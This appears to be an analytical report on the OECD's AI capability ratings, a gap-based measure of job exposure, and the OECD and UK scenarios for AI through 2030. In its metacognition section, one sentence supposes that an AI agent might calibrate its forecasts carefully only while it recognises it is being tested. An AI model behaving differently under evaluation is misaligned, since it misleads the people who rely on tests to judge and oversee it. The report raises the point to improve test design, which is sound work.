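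| | Bereavement desk | Claims assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 3 in social interaction | 1 each in language, problem solving and vision |
| Total | 3 | 3 |
| Largest gap | 3 | 1 |
| Domains in which AI meets the requirement | 8 | 6 |
| Total if AI gained one level in every domain | 2 | 0 |

At the bereavement desk, AI could find the accounts and fill in the forms while a person talked to the customer. Where AI can do only part of a job like this, the OECD expects it to work alongside people who have the abilities it lacks. In claims assessment, AI would be slightly unreliable at every stage, so a person would have to check the reading, the photographs and the decision, and might save little time. But the assessor's job is also the one that AI could do in full after a single round of progress. A ministry that had only the total scores would give both workers the same advice.

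Dividing the work between a human and an AI also depends on whether its parts can be done separately. A teacher who sees from students' faces that an explanation has failed changes it mid-sentence. This takes social interaction, language and problem solving at once, so the social part cannot be handed to a human on its own.

According to InvestmentNews, the OECD found that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Many of the gaps between AI's ratings and what those occupations require must therefore be small. The AI ratings date from November 2024, so some of this spread may already have happened.

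An index can be based on the worst obstacle instead of the sum of the gaps. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses such a measure for individual work activities. Four language models rate how capable the technology is, from 0 to 3, and the activity is also scored for business risk, from 1 to 5. A high enough risk rules out automation regardless of capability. Applied to the OECD's gaps, this rule would put the bereavement desk further from automation than claims assessment, which is the right order if AI is to replace the worker entirely. It would be a poor guide to sharing the work between AI and the worker, because it ignores the eight domains in which AI is good enough. Publishing the nine gaps beside the total would serve both purposes. The OECD's own analysis also depends on the separate gaps, since it finds that language and reasoning systems threaten some occupations while robots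 and machine vision threaten others, so a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker can be equally exposed but need quite different retraining.

### Potential exposure and job losses

The OECD warns that the index measures potential exposure to current AI and does not predict automation or job losses. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, takes the same view of exposure measures in general. In a February 2026 research brief, quoted in the Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026), the ILO calls them early warning indicators and says they "should not be used to forecast job losses".

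A capability gap leaves out most of what an employer considers. A court could keep its clerks because the law requires a human signature, and a small firm could keep its bookkeeper because the software costs more than the bookkeeper's few hours a week. Demand can also grow when a service becomes cheaper. The economist Jeffrey Roach, quoted in InvestmentNews, gives the example of diagnostic imaging centres in the United States, which were hiring in April 2026 because lower costs had brought in more patients. Many people had expected the centres to cut staff as AI took over the analysis.

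For these reasons, the OECD proposes that governments follow up the numbers by asking people in the occupation whether society wants AI to do a given task, whether a system that can do it exists or is on the way, and what people would have to change to work alongside it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues similarly urge policymakers to involve workers and to shift their attention from prediction to preparedness (*AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). The index is probably most useful for deciding which occupations to consult first.

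### Other measures give a different order

Other exposure measures often disagree with the gap index, and sometimes reverse its rankings. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* summarises an OECD report that puts IT professionals, managers, chief executives and engineers among the most exposed workers, and cleaners, farm workers and kitchen staff among the least. The gap index puts chief executives among the furthest from AI and food preparation among the closest. El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (2026) reports on work by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that also ranks doctors and managers near the top for exposure.

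Most of the disagreement comes from how "exposed" is defined. Many recent studies count the tasks that AI could speed up. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, a definition from earlier work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Felstead and colleagues use a threshold of 25% time saved. Lawyers are highly exposed by either test because AI can search case law and draft contracts. In the gap index, AI is far from what a lawyer's job requires, because the job also takes judgement in court and with clients. Both can be true, and the most likely result is that lawyers get through more work. The two approaches would agree for a file clerk.

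A separate OECD ranking of occupations by risk of automation, based on experts' ratings of about a hundred skills, is closer to the gap index. It gives the lowest risk to management and to community and social services. The higher-risk occupations include production, but also construction and mining.

| Measure | Closest to AI, or most at risk | Furthest from AI, or least at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap index | Clerks, production, food preparation | Social services, legal work, education |
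| OECD exposure ranking | IT professionals, managers, engineers | Cleaners, farm workers, food preparation |
| OECD automation risk | Construction, mining, farming, production, transport | Social services, management |

The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports that older measures of computerisation pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while newer ones based on AI's capabilities point to "brain work". The gap index rates AI's capabilities in more detail than most of the newer measures, but its results look more like those of the older ones. This is expected because the index counts everything a job requires, so the jobs that require least will reach zero first.

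Who gets help can depend on which measure is used. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, notes that women are underrepresented in the occupations most exposed to AI but overrepresented in some that may be at higher risk of automation, such as clerical work. A training programme based on the gap index would therefore reach more women than one based on exposure, which would go mostly to men.

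*The Iceberg Index* (2025) is closer to the OECD's approach than the task counts are. It compares the skills needed in 923 occupations with those of AI tools on the same dimensions. However, it rates tools that a firm could deploy, while the OECD rates the state of the art. It also includes the likelihood that an industry will adopt the tools and the economic value of the work. This makes it closer to a forecast but requires more assumptions. Its final figure depends on its adoption estimates, whereas the gap index treats adoption separately.

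### Comparing the index with actual use

Exposure measures should bear some relation to what people do with AI. The Economic Index from the AI company Anthropic offers some evidence of this by matching millions of conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses it to adjust the ratings that language models gave each task, because technical capability doesn't automatically lead to adoption at work. The OECD objects that chat transcripts cover only what people do by chatting, so they can't compare AI with the full range of human abilities. That is a fair reason not to replace the gap index with records of use, but the records could still test its language and problem-solving gaps, though they wouldn't help with robots.

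Surveys give a broader but coarser comparison. The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of December 2026 draws on answers from nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). Daily use is low across occupations, though adoption is higher in information technology, professional services and finance. This pattern fits the task-based measures somewhat better than the gap index, by which office clerks should be early users. The comparison is rough because these are industries, not occupations, and banks employ many clerks.

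Exposure to AI can differ widely from actual use, as it does in Italy. Il Foglio applied the OECD's method to national job statistics and estimated that about 1.8 million office workers are exposed in theory. Yet only 16.4% of Italian firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, double the 2024 share, and firms named a lack of skills as the main obstacle. Even when the gap between AI's ratings and a job's requirements is zero, there is little immediate effect on a clerk whose employer hasn't adopted AI.

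Employment data don't yet show the job losses that a careless reader might expect from the index. El Economista's *La IA no está destruyendo empleos* (2026) reports that in July the OECD found no sign of a general fall in the demand for labour. Unemployment in the OECD area was 4.9%, close to its record low, though the OECD thought that generative AI was probably a factor in young people's difficulty finding work. Karamanli cites OECD evidence that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. That doesn't contradict the gap index, since the occupations that task-based measures class as exposed are often ones in which AI assists skilled workers.

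A proper test would follow the near-zero occupations separately. Roach observes that demand for bookkeeping has declined in the United States, as one would expect from the index, but this is one occupation in one country, and accounting software had been reducing the need for bookkeepers long before ChatGPT. The ILO recommends combining exposure measures with data on employment, wages, moves between jobs and workplace use of AI. There would be good reason to trust the index as an early warning if, over several years, clerical jobs declined faster in firms that adopted AI than in similar firms that did not, and jobs with large gaps showed no such difference.

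## Using the ratings to describe possible futures

The gap index compares jobs with AI as it stood in November 2024. A government deciding how many translators or nurses to train also needs some idea of what AI will be able to do when they qualify, which the nine scales can describe. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the end of the decade and gives each its own capability profile. It is an OECD working paper, so it represents its authors' views and not the OECD's official position.

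In the Progress Stalls scenario, existing methods reach their limits and the AI of 2030 is much like the AI of 2025. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant that can do well-defined computer tasks lasting hours or days, but people have to review its important decisions. In Progress Continues, it carries out professional projects that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work and pursues broad goals that it can revise as circumstances change.

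| Domain | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

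Planners need the scenario descriptions as well as the ratings, because the ratings leave out some of the progress. In Progress Slows, five domains improve by less than a level, so their ratings stay the same as in 2024. Social interaction is rated 3 in both Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but the AI in the first can manage only simple exchanges with several people at once, while the AI in the second maintains lasting relationships with them.

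### How the authors chose the levels

Hobbs and colleagues call the levels hypothetical. They started from the 2024 ratings and assumed that in the four main scenarios the domains would keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so robots lag behind language in all four. They drew on published research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

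The scenarios also include projections of the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. In 2025 the longest such software tasks took an expert 137 minutes, and this length was doubling about every seven months. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling at that pace, about eight times by mid-2030, and reaches 137 × 2^8 = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates each is 10% faster.

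These days are 24 hours long, so the 24 days amount to about 585 hours of work, or nearly fifteen forty-hour weeks. That is far more than the "roughly a month" in the paper's summary of the scenario.

The extrapolations don't determine the levels. They cover seven kinds of task, such as navigating websites or controlling a simulated robot arm, and the authors say that these don't correspond directly to the nine domains. No rule connects 24 days of software work with a 4 in problem solving. A reader can therefore see why a domain might advance but not why it ends at 4 instead of 3. The authors also call the 10% speedup per doubling in Progress Accelerates "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach that scenario in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, and in 2034 if it were 3% faster.

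AI has already passed one of the projections. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the length of software tasks that AI can complete levels off at about four hours. It had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, according to estimates by the evaluation group METR in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). AI progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario assumes.

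The profiles also don't fully match the interviews. The experts expected slower progress in metacognition, and in problem solving outside narrow fields such as mathematics, though they thought rapid progress was possible. Yet in Progress Continues, metacognition and problem solving each rise by two levels, while every other domain rises by one. This isn't a contradiction, because both domains start from a 2 and the steps on an ordinal scale needn't be equal, but the authors don't explain the difference.

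### What the variants add

Each of the four main profiles is rated at least as high as the one before it in every domain, and higher in at least one, so an average would put them in the right order, at 2.4, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.8. If these were the only possible futures, a single score would lose little information. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each scenario, in which some domains get ahead or fall behind.

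| Variant | Main scenario | How its profile differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving 3 instead of 2 |
| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition 3 instead of 2 |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Manipulation and robotic intelligence 3 instead of 2 |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction 2 instead of 3 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction 2 instead of 3; problem solving and knowledge 3 instead of 4 |
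| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision 3 instead of 4; manipulation and robotic intelligence 2 instead of 3 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Manipulation and robotic intelligence 5 instead of 4, so every domain is at 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Above 5 in seven domains; 5 in manipulation and robotic intelligence |

Any formula that treats the domains alike would give AI as a Narrow Tool and Simple AI Agents the same score, because both profiles consist of five 3s and four 2s. But the two would change office work differently. The narrow tool is better at coding and mathematics but loses track on longer tasks, so a person has to connect the steps. The agents are no better at hard problems, but they can monitor their own progress well enough to finish simple computer tasks alone.

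The Socially-Limited AI scenario is one level below Progress Slows in one domain, which lowers the average from 2.9 to 2.8. AI in this scenario can discuss a quarrel described to it in writing, but it copes badly with a live group, where it has to read faces and remember who said what. This limitation would matter far more to a school than to a translation agency.

Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI are more evenly matched. The table compares their profiles with the requirements of two invented jobs. One is an online caseworker who helps the same families for years, and the other is a banquet worker who lays tables, which is a level 3 task on the OECD's manipulation scale.

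| Domain | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI | Caseworker needs | Banquet worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Vision | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
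| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum** | 30 | 30 | | |

The Digital-Only AI and Forgetful AI profiles both add up to 30 and average 3.3. Each leads by one level in three domains and they tie in the other three, so neither dominates, and counting wins gives a draw. Digital-Only AI has the higher median, 4 to 3, while Forgetful AI has a slightly higher geometric mean, 3.26 to 3.22.

Comparing the AIs with the two jobs reveals differences that these scores hide. Forgetful AI meets every requirement of the banquet worker's job but falls one level short of the caseworker's in each of social interaction, problem solving and knowledge, a total gap of 3. Digital-Only AI meets every requirement of the caseworker's job but has a total gap of 3 for the banquet worker's. A labour ministry that knew only the averages would make the same plans for both futures and would contact the wrong workers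 in one of them.

The ratings in a profile also have to be consistent with each other, because some abilities depend on others. Hobbs and colleagues lower social interaction and problem solving in Forgetful AI because both rely on memory. They leave language at 4, although level 4 on the OECD's language scale includes continuous learning, which this AI lacks by definition. The language rating is defensible only if a system can reach a level by meeting most of its description.

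### No probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They conclude that the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out any scenario or variant, and they add that other futures are plausible too. The present ratings from which the profiles start are also uncertain.

The experts consulted had low confidence in their forecasts, which differed widely. The levels they expected for 2030 were close to those in Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some considered Progress Accelerates or even Superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades.

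When specialists disagree this much, precise probabilities would probably mislead. But four columns side by side can make the scenarios look equally likely, when the experts mostly expected one of the middle two. The authors don't say how many experts expected each scenario. As with the present ratings, publishing each expert's choice would have shown how far they agreed.

Each profile also describes AI at a single date. As the authors point out, AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, reaching much the same profile in 2030 as AI that had improved steadily. A college planning a three-year course that starts in 2027 would need to know which had happened.

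### The UK's one number for capability

The Government Office for Science, whose foresight team helps UK departments to plan, writes scenarios that rate capability with one number and add five more for matters that the OECD's scales don't cover. It developed its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote all the scenarios.

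| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high rating isn't always good, so adding up the ratings in a row would be meaningless. A 5 for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that malicious use is less frequent and severe, while a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

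The UK and OECD scales both run from 1 to 5, but the OECD compares AI with people, while the Government Office for Science compares possible futures with one another. Its 1 is the least progress it considers plausible by 2030, and its 5 is the most. Even AI at 1 is substantially more capable than the AI of mid-2026, so today's AI falls below the scale. Only the two ends of each axis have written descriptions, and no scenario uses a 2 or a 4 for capability. Nobody calculated the capability number from ratings of separate domains, so it isn't a composite score.

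An annex describes what AI can do at each capability rating. At a rating of 1, AI outperforms experts at software engineering but otherwise performs about as well as a competent assistant given well-defined tasks, and it guides robots only in controlled places such as factories. At 3, it can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month or longer. At 5, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its robots can handle complex work in many industries.

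These descriptions are close to Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The UK office cites the OECD paper and thanks Hobbs for advice, but it doesn't convert one scale into the other. An official who read both documents could find nearly the same AI rated 1 for capability in one and 4 for language in the other.

No UK scenario matches Progress Stalls. The Government Office for Science expects capabilities to keep rising in every scenario, partly because companies would find new ways to use existing systems. This seems the better assumption, given how quickly AI passed the OECD's four-hour limit for software tasks. But it means officials can't use the UK scenarios to test a plan against a complete halt in progress.

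The single number also can't represent an AI that is unusually forgetful or confined to computers. AI is better at everything in each UK trajectory than in the one before, as it is in the OECD's four main scenarios.

The other five numbers show how much futures with the same AI can differ. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have a 3 for capability, and an OECD profile could not distinguish them. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks, companies mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate work that can be done remotely, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

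The UK scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. The office acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could keep adoption low, but every scenario with a capability rating of 3 or more has an adoption rating of 4 or 5. Officials would have to write their own scenario for a future in which AI is very capable but most firms still don't use it. Italy's low adoption among firms suggests that such a future is quite possible.

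The office chooses the scores to fit each scenario's story rather than measuring them. For example, it lowered capability from 3 to 1 when it turned an earlier scenario, AI Wild West, into Open Frontier, because it wanted the new one to represent a slowdown. The scores aren't always consistent. The office's list of changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

Like the OECD, the office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It recommends stress testing, or checking how a policy would perform in every scenario and adapting it where it fails. This works well for a policy that helps in all five, such as better defences against cyberattacks. It is less helpful for an expensive programme that would succeed in two scenarios and be wasted in the other three, because deciding whether to fund it requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

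### How the health department adapted the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care used the UK framework to test its own plans. It assumed highly capable AI as a baseline because it saw the strategic question as how the country would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It therefore kept only the three scenarios rated 3 or more for capability and extended them further into the future.

The department then defined the other uncertainties for health. Access meant whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale. Security meant whether regulation could manage the risks without making the country less competitive. Adoption included the risk of being locked into one supplier, and global cooperation included whether the UK would build its own AI or buy it. Officials examined what each scenario would mean for the health and care systems, patients, the workforce and equity.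 They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and used the answers to revise the scenarios.

The adaptation makes a general framework useful to people who run hospitals, and it includes questions about suppliers that would never arise from a capability profile. But because the department held AI capability fixed, it could not test a plan that depends on good AI, such as hiring fewer clerks, against a future in which the AI falls short.

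A general assumption of high capability also covers too many kinds of work. Much of health administration needs language and problem solving, while much of social care is physical. Even in the OECD's Progress Accelerates, manipulation reaches only level 4, and helping a person dress is at level 5. The department could keep the UK numbers for adoption and security and add an OECD profile to each scenario. In a Digital-Only version of Transformation Economy, for example, software might take over most appointment letters while care homes need as many staff as before to help residents dress.

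## Keeping the ratings up to date

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 start from ratings that were 15 months old when the scenarios came out. The table follows the same nine ratings from the month the experts settled them. Its last column shows how much the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have grown since then if it doubled every seven months, the rate Hobbs and colleagues report.

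| Date | Event | Age of the ratings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Experts settle the ratings | 0 months | None |
| June 2025 | The OECD publishes them | 7 months | 2 times |
| February 2026 | The scenarios use them as a baseline | 15 months | 4 times |
| May 2026 | The OECD publishes the job measure | 18 months | 6 times |
| December 2026 | | 25 months | 12 times |

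Software isn't one of the nine domains, so nobody can convert the last column into levels. That column probably understates the growth in software. The longest tasks in the 2025 data that Hobbs and colleagues used took a person 137 minutes, and the estimate for February 2026 was about 12 hours.

Hobbs and colleagues use information up to October 2025 but take the ratings of late 2024 as AI's position in 2025. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI levels off soon after 2025, and all nine ratings for 2030 are the same as in November 2024. The scenario therefore assumes that no system released in 2025 changed a rating. Yet the paper reports that AI reached gold-medal standard that year at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of the main university programming contest. The assumption could still be right, because each level covers a wide range of ability, but no panel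 had checked it.

The abstract of the May 2026 job measure refers to "current AI capabilities" without dating them. In June 2026 the OECD's project page still listed no ratings newer than those of November 2024, so the measure almost certainly used the 2024 ratings. Readers could easily miss how old the ratings were. In *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, Wealth Professional told investment advisers which workers AI could displace "now".

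Old ratings have little effect on the measure's findings about clerks, because a gap of zero stays at zero as AI improves. They matter more for jobs with small gaps. Suppose a job needs level 3 in problem solving and in metacognition, and AI already meets its other requirements. On the 2024 ratings, the job's score is 2. If AI has since gained one level in each of those two domains, the score is 0, and the worker belongs in the group an employment service should contact first.

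### What the OECD planned and what it has done

The OECD set out its plans for the indicators when it released them.

| Plan | Timetable | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Online repository for benchmarks | June 2025 | Opened with the release |
| First update of the ratings | Start of 2026 | None listed by June 2026 |
| Monthly expert survey | Recruit in 2025, start in 2026 | No results listed by June 2026 |
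| Study of likely breakthroughs | 2026 | None listed by June 2026; a separate OECD team published the scenarios |
| New tests | Workshop in 2026, development from 2027 | No workshop listed by June 2026 |

By February 2026, the update was overdue. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was receiving comments on a European Commission forum that month, still described the indicators as a beta version. The team's two priorities for the year were keeping the indicators up to date and linking AI's capabilities to jobs. It asked forum members to suggest evidence for the first, and released the job measure in May.

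To update the ratings, the OECD planned to follow scores on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, search the literature for new benchmarks, and summarise the results in statements for its network of researchers to check. The monthly survey, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't test.

The repository depends on researchers sending in their tests, and the OECD and its experts decide which are suitable. It will probably receive the most tests in domains that already have many. Manipulation and social interaction have a greater need for the new testing programme, whose development doesn't begin until 2027.

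### Problem solving: the boundary between 2 and 3

In 2024 the experts thought LLMs were too brittle for level 3 in problem solving because the models hallucinated. They thought the same of the preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

Two years later, AI was settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations need an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

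These proofs are little evidence of level 3 ability, because the step from level 2 to level 3 on the OECD's scale depends on how a problem is posed. A conjecture is stated in the exact terms of its field, which puts it at level 1 or 2 however hard it is to prove. At level 3, AI has to turn a problem in everyday language into a structured form, as with the word problems on a school mathematics test. The level also includes social and ethical reasoning about described situations.

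Paid freelance work is closer to this boundary, because clients explain what they want in their own words. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Hobbs and colleagues cite another 2025 test, which used precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. Graders rated AI's work at least as good as a person's 47.6% of the time. The freelance projects were probably harder in other ways too, but the difference is what one would expect if AI did much better when somebody else had already defined the problem.

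In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3% on the freelance index. A system that fails more than half the time isn't robust at that work. But a whole project is much harder than a word problem, so the result is good evidence that the 2024 verdict of brittleness needs to be reassessed. The panel should do this with problems as difficult as those in the level 3 descriptor. It would have to test social and ethical reasoning separately, because the proofs and projects provide little evidence about it.

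The panel would also have to agree on what level 3 means. The OECD illustrates this level, the midpoint of the scale, with an imaginary epidemic in which AI detects the outbreak in scattered data, runs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and finds a treatment. An expert thinking of that example would require far more of an AI system at level 3 than an expert thinking of word problems.

### Metacognition: knowing what it doesn't know

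LLMs did not reach level 3 in metacognition because they struggled to take in unfamiliar information and to evaluate their own knowledge. The evidence was already old in 2024, since the OECD's detailed account discusses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and relies on three benchmarks from 2021 and 2022. The OECD left AI agents released in 2025 for the next edition.

The 2026 evidence on whether AIs notice their own mistakes is indirect. An AI that completes a 12-hour software task must notice at least some of them. But Bengio and colleagues found that models still struggled to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. The freelance index counts only the finished project, so it doesn't show whether an agent that hands in bad work knows the work is bad.

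It would help to add a small step to the test in which the agent estimates, before grading, how likely each project is to meet the client's standard. Researchers could then compare these estimates with the results. An agent would show the kind of self-knowledge that level 3 describes if, for example, 40% of the projects it rated 40% likely to succeed did succeed, and 90% of those it rated 90% likely.

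Testers would need to disguise such a test, because an agent that recognised it might be careful about its forecasts only while it lasted.

The level 3 descriptor for metacognition therefore needs reassessing at least as much as the one for problem solving. ADeLe would be a sensible place to start, since it already grades how much a question depends on knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

### Manipulation: from factory arms to the dinner table

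Factory robot arms stayed at level 2 in 2024 because they did badly when objects or their positions varied widely. Setting a table, the OECD's example of a level 3 task, involves a lot of this variation.

There is much less evidence on manipulation. Very few benchmarks compare several robots over time, so an updater can't just look up the latest scores. Hobbs and colleagues use tests of a simulated robot arm, on which AI in 2025 could complete tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. Simulation leaves out much of what makes level 3 difficult, such as a wet glass that slips. In the Government Office for Science's least advanced scenarios for 2030, AI-guided robots are still confined to controlled places such as factories.

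None of this shows that robots have reached level 3, but an old rating of 2 isn't evidence that they haven't. The panel needs a trial with real objects. Several robots could each set a table a hundred times in unfamiliar rooms, with different crockery and a time limit, and the organisers would publish every failure. A company's video of one successful attempt would not be enough, because the OECD rates reliable performance.

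### Three reasons for a rating to rise

If the next edition raises a domain from level 2 to level 3, the reason could be better AI, better evidence or a revised scale. A new creativity benchmark, for instance, might show that the systems of 2024 were better than the experts thought. The OECD has also said that it may harmonise its treatment of hallucination. If it moved the evaluation of one's own knowledge from level 3 to level 4 in metacognition, level 3 would become easier to reach without any change in AI.

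An updater can separate the three by re-rating an old system, the best one from the previous edition. The table shows three invented domains whose ratings all go from 2 to 3.

| What the panel rates | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, old evidence, old scale | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old system, new evidence, old scale | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Old system, new evidence, new scale | 2 | 3 | 3 |
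| New system, new evidence, new scale | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reason for the rise** | AI improved | Evidence improved | Scale changed |

In case A, a labour ministry should respond to the change, in case B it should ask whether it had been underestimating AI, and in case C it can carry on as before. If it had only the old and new ratings, it would see the same rise in all three cases.

The same experts should make all the new judgements at the same time, because a change in interpretation can look like a change in AI capabilities, as it did in the OECD's numeracy studies.

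### A procedure for each edition

The OECD's outline of its update covers new scores and new benchmarks, but not the re-rating of old systems. A fuller procedure would have four steps:

1. Give each scale a version number, and print it beside the rating with the date of the evidence, for example "metacognition 2, scale version 1, evidence to November 2024". Keep every old version online.
2. Choose a few reference systems in each domain, such as GPT-4o and AIBO for social interaction, and save their test answers and recordings. Companies withdraw old models, and later editions will need something to rate.
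3. Rate the reference systems and the new ones on both the old scale and the new one.
4. Publish a reason for every change, naming the evidence and the part of the descriptor that it meets. Give a reason for unchanged ratings too, since "no new evidence" and "new evidence, same level" mean different things.

Rating the new systems on both scales matters because the results may differ. If version 2 splits one broad level of version 1 into two, a new model might reach a higher level than GPT-4o on version 2 but the same level on version 1. The panel should then publish both results and explain the split.

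Rewriting a scale also affects everything that uses it. The job measure compares about 900 occupations with AI in nine domains, or some 8,100 requirement levels. If the OECD moved a skill from level 3 to level 4 of a scale, it would have to check every occupation that needs that skill. Otherwise it would be comparing AI's level on the new scale with job requirements set on the old one. The 2030 scenarios would need the same check. This is a strong reason to change descriptors rarely and several at a time, even if the OECD revises the ratings often.

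### How often to update

The OECD's technical report calls for continuous updating, but a full review takes many people. The first edition had 32 authors and 25 reviewers. If the ratings were updated very often, some of the changes would also be due to chance.

Suppose specialists are evenly divided on whether AI has reached level 3 in some domain. Each month the OECD asks twelve of them, chosen at random, and publishes a rating of 3 if at least seven say it has. The rating would be 3 in about 39% of months, and it would change from one month to the next 47% of the time even if AI's abilities stayed the same. If 80% of specialists thought AI had reached level 3, the rating would change less than 4% of the time. Chance matters mostly near the boundary between two levels, where language was in November 2024. Ratings from a fixed panel would be steadier, because most people would repeat last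 month's answer.

The OECD could publish the share of experts who say yes each month, but raise the rating only after at least eight of the twelve have said yes two months in a row. If experts in the field were evenly divided, any given pair of months would pass that test by chance less than 4% of the time. If 80% of them said yes, it would pass 86% of the time, so the rule would delay the increase by a month or two.

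The harm from infrequent updating is harder to see, because a rating from 2024 looks the same in 2026. In a comment on the OECD's call for evidence, Edgar Prieto Sarrat pointed out that health and education systems reform over several years while AI can change within months. A college that revises its courses every five years needs a current rating when it decides what to change, but it doesn't need monthly ratings.

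The *International AI Safety Report* publishes shorter updates between its annual editions. The second key update, published in November 2025, reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

A similar arrangement would suit the OECD's ratings. A panel would review all nine domains once a year. Between reviews, the OECD would use a short note to mark a rating "under review" whenever strong new evidence appeared at the boundary between two levels. It would have marked problem solving in 2026, and probably metacognition too. The job measure could then give two scores for each affected occupation, one using the published levels and one with the marked domains raised by a level.
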